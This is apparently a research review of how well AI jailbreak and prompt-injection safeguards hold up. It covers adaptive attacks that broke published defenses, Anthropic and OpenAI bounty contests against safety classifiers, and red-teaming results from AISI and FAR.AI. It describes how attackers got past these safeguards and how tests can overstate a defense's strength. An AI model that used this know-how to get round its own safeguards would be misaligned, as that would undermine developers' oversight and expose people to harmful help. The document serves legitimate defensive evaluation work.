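JBShield looks for signs of a jailbreak in the model's activations. Its developers reported a 0% success rate for an attack adapted to it. Derya and Sunar later attacked it with white-box access. Their first method succeeded only 6.1% of the time, but their final one reached 53.4% in the best setting and averaged 46.2% over five settings. These percentages exclude requests for which the attack program produced nothing to try; counting all 100 requests, the best result is about 47%. Against the full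 version of JBShield, which also adjusts the model's activations, the highest rate was 30.7%.

Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement. Their own adaptive attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. The JBShield paper had also reported a good result against its own adaptive attack, so the 7% figure needs independent confirmation.

### Why static tests mislead

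A static test can become useless because models improve. Without any defense, GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack in the AgentDojo tests, but adaptive search beat it 75% of the time. If a filter were added to that model, a 0% attack success rate on the static test would not show whether the filter worked. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found the same problem with a recent model. Attacks never succeeded on a selection of older benchmark cases, with or without a defense. On newly written cases, which were unfamiliar but not adapted to any defense, the attack success rate was 17.5% without a defense and 20% with MELON.

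Defenses can also fit the test too closely. If a developer trains a filter on well-known attacks and then tests it on similar ones, a good score may mean only that the filter recognizes that style of attack. Zhan and colleagues' results help separate this problem from the effect of greater effort by the attacker. Against a filter that blocks unnatural-looking text, attacks optimized by a program succeeded on the first agent 24% of the time when the optimization ignored the filter and 76% of the time when it took the filter into account. For a defense that rephrases incoming text, the figures on the second agent were 8% and 54%.

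Adaptive attackers also do better because they can try repeatedly. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, describes a 2026 benchmark in which a language model attacks other models in 21 scenarios, sees each response and changes its approach for the next round. The defending model has no memory of earlier rounds. The attacker's success rate was 0–1% on the first round and reached 8.3–19.0% over 15 rounds.

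Repeated attempts could produce that increase even if the attacker learned nothing between rounds. If every round had an independent 1% chance of success, 15 rounds would produce at least one success about 14% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore show that a one-shot test greatly underestimates what a persistent attacker can do, but their main comparison cannot separate the effect of persistence from that of adaptation. They also found that the choice of attacker matters, since pooling three attacking models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall failure rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario Opus failed 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7%.

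Extrapolating from one attempt can also overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. Anthropic figures cited by Narisetty and colleagues show that adaptive prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be about 38% after ten attempts, close to the reported figure, but over 99% after a hundred. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, and repetition alone did not overcome them.

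### Defenses by system design

Some newer defenses against prompt injection limit what a model can do if an injection fools it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls these system-level defenses because they enforce security outside the model, for example by separating privileges and checking tool use. In CaMeL, the best-known example, one model sees the user's request and writes a plan, and a second model, which cannot use tools, reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from, so text in an email cannot add a new step such as sending money.

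CaMeL's developers reported no successful injections within its threat model, and the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of the twelve defenses they tested. In these designs the agent fixes its plan before it sees the attacker's text, so their attack would necessarily have failed in most of the selected scenarios. Their result, that all twelve defenses were broken, therefore excludes what may be the most robust kind of defense.

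Evidence from adaptive tests is still thin. Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions. They used a small open model and ran the experiment three times. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent. With Progent, the standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and an attack adapted to it succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, and they acknowledge that it may have been weak. They work for LaunchSafe, a company building security tools on the same principle. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

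*The Devil is in the Context* found the lowest attack success rate for CaMeL, 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, a filter, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 cases. CaMeL's advantage over PromptArmor may therefore be only two attacks.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations with an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from the models. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A simpler defense, which used ordinary code to check the model's output, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This result is encouraging for secrets that code can recognize, but code cannot recognize dangerous chemistry advice in the same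 way.

System design has a similar limit. It controls actions, and CaMeL explicitly excludes attacks whose only effect is misleading text. The harm from a jailbreak is usually the text itself, so a defense that stops commands in an email from triggering actions offers little help against jailbreaks. These defenses are the best candidates for survivors in the language-model record, but they mostly belong in a different reference class from safeguards against harmful answers.

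### When success is harder to measure

Rando and colleagues argue that language models are harder to defend because text attacks lack clear limits. This also makes test results harder to judge. Some studies even let the attacker retrain the model, which makes it harder for researchers to agree on which attacks a defense should stop.

They also describe how a test can make a defense look stronger than it is. If one language model filters answers and a similar one grades the results, both will tend to miss the same harmful answers, so the defense can score almost perfectly without being effective. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes results hard to repeat. Automated search for attacks works less well on text than on images, so defenders have no equivalent of AutoAttack to use as a minimum test.

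Grading errors can also exaggerate how often defenses break, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that these errors add up over repeated attempts just as real successes do. If a grader wrongly reports success on 1% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, a hundred failed attempts will produce at least one false success about 63% of the time. Human checking, as in the studies by Nasr and Li and their colleagues, is the obvious remedy. Tests on agents mostly avoid the problem because they check for a definite action, such as sending an email. The evidence from prompt injections is therefore somewhat more reliable than the evidence from jailbreaks, even though jailbreaks bear more directly on whether a model will give harmful help.

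Rando and colleagues acknowledge that preventing a jailbreak might be simpler than making a classifier robust, since the system only has to avoid certain behavior and need not answer every input correctly. They also acknowledge that a safeguard might be good enough if it works with high probability. The defenses that failed more than 90% of the time are still inadequate under either view, but a new safeguard could be easier to build than the record of image defenses suggests.

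The studies in the table below overlap, so adding their counts together would count some defenses more than once. Zhan et al. and Nasr et al. both tested Protect AI's detector and Prompt Sandwiching, and Li et al. and Nasr et al. both tested Circuit Breakers.

| Study | How sampled | Number attacked | Number broken | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Recent defenses not built against one particular attack | 4 | 4, mostly with multi-turn attacks that the original tests had left out | None |
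| Zhan and colleagues | Representative types of prompt-injection defense | 8 | 8, all above 50% | None |
| Nasr and colleagues | Chosen to cover four families; system designs such as CaMeL left out | 12 | 12, most above 90% | None; PIGuard held best, at 71% |
| *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* | Configurations for protecting secrets | 9 | All that relied on the model | Output check in ordinary code |
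| Derya and Sunar | One defense with a reported rate of 0% | 1 | 1, at up to 53.4% | None |
| Narisetty and colleagues | One open-source system design | 1 | 0, in a small test with a weak attack | Progent |

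## Public challenges and bounties against production classifiers

Researchers can freely attack published defenses because the code is usually public. They have far less opportunity to attack production classifiers, whose internals only the developer can see. Much of the public evidence about these classifiers therefore comes from contests that developers run. The developer chooses a list of forbidden questions, gives participants access to a guarded model and pays those who get answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have run about a dozen such contests since 2024, and the rules and amount of reporting have varied widely.

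### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic ran the first bounty on its Constitutional Classifiers over two months through HackerOne, which manages such programs. Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment. They counted 183 participants as active because they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

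Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had to find one method that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all ten. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions its method got the model to answer. An answer passed if an automated grader gave it at least half of an unguarded model's average score. For most of the program, participants could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed. Anthropic also described the system's architecture to them.

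None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that level, although nine answered more than six. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

The familiar figure of 3,000 hours is conservative. Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate with participants' self-reported hours, which may have inflated it.

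The system was a prototype whose makers put robustness first. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. Attacks are easier to block at that refusal rate than at one customers will tolerate.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues blamed the deployment rather than the classifier and did not count the report. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but a real attacker would still have had the answers.

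### The public demo of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. It had improved the classifiers since the bounty, and they now added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic. The demo also covered a narrower subject than the bounty, with eight questions about chemical weapons arranged as levels.

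Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Its chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count probably leaves out people who gave up before that.

Anthropic offered no prize at first. On the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. The borderline jailbreak needed substantial changes for some questions, and for the last question it needed parts of the answer supplied in advance. The other two participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid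 the four a total of $55,000.

On February 9, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that someone had passed every level of the demo but that nobody had found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). Four days later, Anthropic announced that somebody had found one. If the demo had lasted five days instead of seven, it would have ended as the bounty did, with no universal jailbreak reported.

Two features made the demo easier than a real attack. The automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate suspicious users and update its filters. Some grader errors made the demo harder. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, but Anthropic found that regrading would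 have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of all submissions.

Later summaries conflate the two events. In a 2026 post about its next generation of classifiers, Anthropic wrote that participants in its bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak. Participants in the demo found it, against a different system with different questions, and the bounty produced none. Combining the hours from both events would give a rate of one universal jailbreak in roughly 7,000 or 8,000 hours, which is not accurate for either system.

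### Later versions of the classifiers

In May 2025, Anthropic opened another invitation-only bounty, on an updated and unreleased version of the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak and closed the program on May 18. Four days later, it moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4.

The announcement includes no results, but Cunningham and colleagues very probably published them the following January. Their paper covers red teaming of systems guarding the same two models, with top prizes between $25,000 and $35,000. Participants again tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack that got answers to more than five, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

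Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system. Four of those attacks got the model to answer all eight questions, and by the finders' own accounts they took an average of 27 hours each. Participants found two high-risk vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4, which had the new classifier that scores the answer together with the prompt. One of the two got the model to answer all eight questions and took 100 hours to develop.

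Anthropic then tried a setup on Opus 4 that used less compute, in which a small classifier passed suspicious exchanges to a larger one. Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities, after 33 hours on average. None was universal, but experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this version.

The production version guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, participants found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. For this version and the one before it, Anthropic raised the top prize to $35,000 and added a bonus for especially detailed answers. It also replaced four of the eight questions and let participants practice on the old ones.

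Since the campaigns differed in size, Cunningham and colleagues compare the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The rate fell from 0.0187 for the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system to about 0.009 for both versions on Opus 4 and 0.005 for the production version. These rates are based on very few vulnerabilities. If the production version had been no stronger than the first Opus 4 version, and discoveries came at random, a campaign of 198,000 queries would still have produced at most one high-risk vulnerability about 48% of the time. If it had been as weak as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system, this would have happened about 12% of the time. The evidence that the classifiers improved over the whole series is therefore fairly good, but the final drop, to the production version, could easily be luck.

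### Claude Fable 5

Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran a bounty on the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. SC Media, citing the model's system card, reports that participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, but did find two that worked only on specific tasks. Based on the bounty and other tests, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes breaking the cyber safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

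This effort was smaller than any earlier one with a published estimate of hours, and the model was much more capable. The subject had also changed from weapons to hacking, so the result is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, and Anthropic disputed the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

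Quartz (2026) reported that when Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 in July, it announced a HackerOne program through which security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. This program has no fixed list of questions to clear. Anthropic does not appear to have published any results from it by early December 2026.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has published the rules of its bounties but apparently none of the outcomes. The first, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. Testing began on July 29, 2025. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got answers to all ten biology and chemistry questions from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI chose the participants from invited experts and applicants, and all of them had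 to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) had the same prizes and number of questions, and testing began on September 16. Its rules also required that the winning prompt not trigger moderation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and kept the top prize at $25,000. OpenAI replaced the fixed second prize with possible smaller payments for partial success. Participants could attack the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application, between April 28 and July 27, according to Cyber Security News (2026). On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private program, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the prize to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

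As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have announced whether anyone has won any of these prizes, how many people have tried, or for how long. The lack of an announcement is not evidence that the safeguards held, because under the nondisclosure agreement outsiders could not tell whether anyone had succeeded. The higher prize is not evidence either, since OpenAI might have doubled it because nobody had won or because it wanted better participants.

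OpenAI's main winning condition is also narrower than Anthropic's because it requires one prompt for all the questions, whereas Anthropic asks for a method that works across them. An attacker could therefore get every answer from OpenAI's model using three different prompts and still miss the top prize.

### Money, hours and entry

The first Anthropic bounty paid participants an average of about $20 per estimated hour, and the demo paid about $15. The few who succeeded could earn much more. A universal jailbreak that took 27 hours in May 2025 was worth up to $25,000, or more than $900 an hour. But nobody could know in advance who would succeed, so a skilled person with other work might reasonably stay away.

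The prizes are also low compared with what companies pay for other flaws. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reported that OpenAI raised its rewards for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000, more than three times the current prize for a universal biology jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants might have found stronger attacks with sufficient incentives, since they were paid once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's. An attacker with a valuable target may also prefer to keep a working jailbreak rather than sell it to the developer.

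Total hours are a poor measure of how hard anyone tried. The estimated total for the first bounty averages about 26 hours per active participant over two months, and the demo's averages about 11. The four universal jailbreaks of 2025 took 27 hours on average, and the one on Opus 4 took 100. A group of people who mostly stop early may therefore find less in 3,000 hours than persistent people find in a few hundred. Some participants were much more persistent than the averages suggest, but Anthropic has not published how the hours were distributed, which would be more useful than the total.

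These results don't show whether open entry works better than invitation. The open demo produced a universal jailbreak and the first invited bounty did not, but the demo system also refused far fewer requests and its grader gave faster feedback. Invited participants also found universal jailbreaks in 2025. Inviting people lets the developer share details of the system, as Anthropic did, and keeps dangerous answers among people it has vetted. But it excludes anyone who won't apply, wait for approval or sign a nondisclosure agreement, and some of the best attackers may be among them.

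### Counting only universal jailbreaks

On the day the demo opened, the software developer Simon Willison said he was disappointed that Anthropic's first bounty had asked for a single universal jailbreak. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps in the protection.

The bounty's results partly support this objection. Four reports answered even the hardest of the ten questions at half detail, and more than 30 answered the easiest. The participants as a group therefore got past the safeguard on every question, although no single report did. People who shared their methods would have had at least a partial answer to each question. An expert stuck on one step of a process might need only one answer.

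Anthropic chose the criterion because a beginner needs help at many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, about the success rate of their best participant, and otherwise gets partial information. For a process with ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is about 0.6%. The model is deliberately rough. Real attackers can retry a failed step or look it up elsewhere, and some already know most of the process.

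The partial successes may also be overstated. According to Sharma and colleagues, most of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grader, for instance with very long answers that gained points through their length. They think many of these answers were much less useful than the scores suggest.

Willison's objection applies more to the headline than to the payments, because the first bounty paid for partial success. Cunningham and colleagues partly addressed it by reporting every attack that answered more than five of eight questions. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which gives participants less reason to look for narrow ones.

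A count of universal jailbreaks is a sensible summary for a weapons program with many steps, but it leaves out much of what matters for cyberattacks, where a single working exploit can do serious damage. Anthropic seems to accept this in its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. Breadth is only one of four factors, alongside the capability an attacker gains, the effort needed to use the jailbreak and how easily others could find it. Anthropic can also raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if a specific output is dangerous enough.

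### Who sets the rules and reports the results

In all of these contests, the developer chose the questions, participants, grading standard and closing date, and decided which successes counted. In the demo, Anthropic ruled that two people with detailed answers to all eight questions did not have universal jailbreaks, and that a third was a borderline case. These rulings may well be right, but outsiders cannot check them without seeing the attacks, which Anthropic has good reason not to publish.

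Anthropic has reported results that reflect badly on its own systems. It reported the four universal jailbreaks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet about eight months after that bounty closed, in a paper that presented a better system. A footnote in the same paper says that outside experts succeeded against the two-stage version. A company has an obvious motive to announce a null result at once and to wait until it has a replacement before reporting a failure. Anyone who collects announcements shortly after each contest will therefore overestimate how often safeguards hold.

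### None found

If somebody finds a universal jailbreak during a public challenge, that proves one exists, and the time it took puts an upper limit on the effort required. A null result is weaker evidence, because it shows only that those participants didn't find one under those rules before the closing date.

The bounty on the two-stage version missed the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found, even with 569,000 queries. A smaller campaign can easily miss more. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system. At that rate, again assuming that discoveries come at random, a campaign of 198,000 queries would find none about a third of the time. The null result for the production version therefore makes it less likely that this version is as weak as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system, but does not rule it out.

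Attackers found universal jailbreaks for four of the six versions of Anthropic's weapons classifiers that have published results. The exceptions are the prototype that refused 44% of traffic and the production version, which had faced only 1,736 hours of bounty work when Cunningham and colleagues reported on it. This record is better than that of the research defenses, most of which failed completely, and the successful attacks took days of skilled work. But it gives little reason to assume that a new version has no universal jailbreak just because its first bounty found none.

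In the table, a dash means that there is no figure to report.

| Challenge | Entry | Winning condition | Top prize | Participants and effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Invited | One method for ten weapons questions | $15,000 | 183 active; over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, public demo on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, February 2025 | Open | One method for eight chemical-weapons questions | $20,000 | 339; about 3,700 hours | Four passed all levels; one universal, one borderline |
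| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, May 2025 | Invited | One method for eight weapons questions | $25,000 | 695,000 queries | 13 high-risk, four of them universal |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, single classifier, from May 2025 | Invited | Same | $25,000–$35,000 | 226,000 queries | Two high-risk, one of them universal |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, two-stage version | Bounty program | Same, with four new questions | $35,000 | 569,000 queries | Five high-risk, none universal; outside experts found universal ones |
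| Anthropic, production version on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bounty program | Same as two-stage version | $35,000 | 1,736 hours; 198,000 attempts | One high-risk, none universal |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 before launch, 2026 | Public, according to SC Media | Cyber jailbreaks | — | About 1,000 hours; 100,000 attempts | No universal; two task-specific |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5, from July 2026 | Security researchers | Any potential cyber jailbreak | — | — | None published |
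| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, from July 2025 | Vetted | One prompt for ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 | — | None published |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, from September 2025 | Vetted | Same, without triggering moderation | $25,000 | — | None published |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April–July 2026 | Vetted | One prompt for five biology questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000, later $50,000 | — | None published |
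| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 onward, from July 2026 | Vetted | Universal jailbreak for a set biology challenge | $50,000 | — | None published |

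## Testing by independent institutes

In the bounties, the developers chose the questions and judged the answers. Two outside organizations, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and FAR.AI, have tested production safeguards from several developers and published the results. AISI is a government body with about 100 employees, and FAR.AI is a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California.

### AISI's record

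AISI's red team looks for universal jailbreaks, usually by agreement with the system's developer. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by December 2025 the team had found one for every system it had tested. The report makes this claim without giving the number of systems whose safeguards the team attacked, though AISI has studied more than 30 leading systems overall. The answers the team obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

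In a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the red team, described how long the team took to get two models to help with biological misuse. The first took about 10 minutes because an already public attack worked on it. The second, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and required a new attack.

That is roughly a 40-fold difference, but it rests on one measurement per model, and luck affects how soon anyone finds an attack. If the two models were equally hard to break and discoveries came at random, the later model would take at least 40 times as long in only about 2% of comparisons. Luck alone therefore probably doesn't explain the difference, although AISI may have picked this pair because the contrast was so large.

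AISI didn't name the models. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described a 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which suggests two successive models from one company. AISI itself referred only to two leading systems, so part of the difference could come from comparing models from different companies.

### Domain, developer and access

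The time needed to break a model also varies widely among models of the same age. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. Davies described one model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

AISI attributes the gap between domains partly to filters that developers build for a single subject. Biological misuse may also be easier to block because fewer legitimate users ask similar questions. Even within a protected domain, the team found harmful requests that a model answered without a jailbreak. Biology safeguards that take a long time to break are therefore weak evidence about the same company's safeguards in other domains, such as fraud.

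Models with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download, are much easier to break, by a factor of 15 according to a summary published with Davies's talk. An attacker can easily remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any separate filters, and the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

AISI found only a weak relationship between models' capability and their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands an encoding or language that a weaker filter does not.

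Davies concludes that targeted investment has driven most of the improvement. That fits the large gaps between domains within a single model, which general intelligence can't easily explain. But AISI has not published a measure of each company's spending, so the evidence against capability as the cause is stronger than the evidence for investment. Either way, a developer's claim that its new model is smarter should do little to raise our confidence in its safeguards.

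### AISI's tests in 2026

AISI does not appear to have published a second trends report by late November 2026, but some later results are public. A New York Times article from May, republished in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reported that AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. By then, AISI had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Gemini. In February, it had announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

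The most detailed update comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. AISI tested the safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI made changes after each. In every round AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

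AISI could read the exact policy wording and the reasoning of the model monitoring conversations, and it saw the classifiers' labels in real time. Ordinary attackers see none of this. "Within hours" therefore describes what skilled testers can do with unusual access, and outsiders would probably need longer.

OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU hours. With the safeguards on, the model initially solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks using the best jailbreak from that search, compared with 83% when nothing was blocked. After further changes, it solved none with that jailbreak. AISI's experts found working jailbreaks in hours, which suggests that even a huge amount of computing is a poor substitute for skilled people with good access.

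### FAR.AI's leaderboard

AISI rarely says which model gave which result, but FAR.AI names the models on its leaderboard and runs the same attacks on all of them. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online communities. A program combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red teamer assembled another 500.

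The researchers wrote or adapted 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for specific technical information that has little legitimate use, and half state a harmful aim more openly. Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If an attack worked on at least half of those, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they ran it on all 72. They applied their 75% standard for a universal jailbreak to the results on the full set.

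| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per universal jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding one, by domain, except biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–$206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–$581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | More than $14,200 |

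The researchers found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. This agrees with AISI's finding that developers defend biology best, but grading errors may explain part of the result. People who checked a sample of the automated grades found that the graders had missed 33% of the successful biology jailbreaks, more than in any other domain. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% standard. False alarms were rare, at 2.3% overall, so the universal jailbreaks the researchers counted are more reliable than the counts of zero.

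### How FAR.AI estimated the cost

The simplest estimate is the amount the researchers spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found, which gives the widely quoted figures of $58 and $278. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a figure of $24 for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 alone.

An attacker, however, needs only one universal jailbreak and has to confirm that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also modeled someone who takes candidate attacks in random order and tries each on eight requests. If a candidate works on at least half of them, the attacker continues to 103 requests, enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is

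$$C=\bar c\,\times\,(8+95\,\bar s)\,\times\,\frac{N}{W}\,\times\,r$$

*c̄* is the average price of one attempt, and *s̄* is the share of candidates that pass the first check. *N* is the number of candidates tested and *W* is the number expected to pass both checks, so the attacker must try roughly *N*/*W* candidates. The factor *r*, which is at least 1, raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find than ten unrelated tricks.

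With this method, the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyberattack domain rises from $24 to $206. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs at least $307 to break in every domain, so the claim that it broke for under $300 holds only for the simple average. The models rank in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single dollar figure.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, *W* was zero, so the formula would give an infinite cost. The researchers instead set *W* to about 3, because after seeing no successes, one can be 95% confident that the expected number was at most 3. With 1,000 random candidates, an attacker would then have to try at least 333 on average, at a cost of about $14,200.

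That figure is an average, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 candidates were universal, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding one among the first hundred, for less than a third of the money. The estimate is also $14,200 for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the researchers also found nothing. It seems to depend on the size of the search rather than on the model, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

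These costs include only the fees for using the models, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They leave out the attacker's time and the cost of replacing banned accounts.

### Why static attacks understate weakness

Timm and colleagues used only static attacks, because adaptive searches across so many attacks and requests would have been too expensive. A real attacker can use adaptive methods as well as everything in FAR.AI's toolkit. Any jailbreak the test finds is a real weakness, but the test can miss others, so its results are only a lower bound on how weak a model is.

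Some expertise made a large difference, even though the red teamer had not tailored the attacks to any model. These attacks were universal about 12 times as often as the random ones against Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The published costs are based on random search, so an experienced attacker would probably spend far less on these two models.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a static test can miss. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in mid-July 2026, but AISI had found some in every round of testing before launch. The two results are compatible, since OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported and AISI had much better access. But AISI expected more to be found, and a zero on the leaderboard is only weak evidence against that. In early August, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a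 universal jailbreak that had elicited help with cyberattacks from the same model, possibly one that AISI had found. Adam Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive, so this report does not come from a rival.

### Whether a safeguard breaks, and how soon

AISI broke both models in Davies's comparison, the earlier one in 10 minutes and the later one in over 7 hours. Someone who looked only at whether each model was broken would conclude that safeguards had not improved. A one-hour limit on AISI's experts would distinguish the two models, but a full-day limit would not, because the experts would break both.

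AISI's record therefore supports a high prior that a universal jailbreak exists for a new system, even a well-defended one. Whether an attacker will find it within an hour depends on the domain and the developer, and a count of broken systems doesn't account for either.

Seven hours is still only one working day for an expert. AISI expects a novice to take far longer to develop a similar attack, so the extra time may stop many people who would have used a public jailbreak. It would not stop a well-funded group, and once somebody has found a jailbreak, others may be able to use it without repeating the work.

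Hours and dollars are also hard to compare. At $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound for the two strongest models. That ratio doesn't measure how much harder those models are to break than the one AISI tested, because FAR.AI priced a random search through known techniques, while AISI timed people who could invent new ones. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and it depends on who is attacking. In Anthropic's 2025 bounties, universal jailbreaks took, on average, far longer than seven hours to find.

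### Cooperation and skill

Both organizations depend to some extent on the companies they test. According to The Star, AISI has no regulatory power and shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Developers who cooperate give its testers access that makes safeguards easier to break, but these developers may also have the strongest safeguards. The first effect would make breaks more likely and the second less likely, and the published figures don't show which is larger.

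FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many developers, and it sent them the full leaderboard report for factual corrections before publication. It still published poor results for two large companies by name. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to fix the problems.

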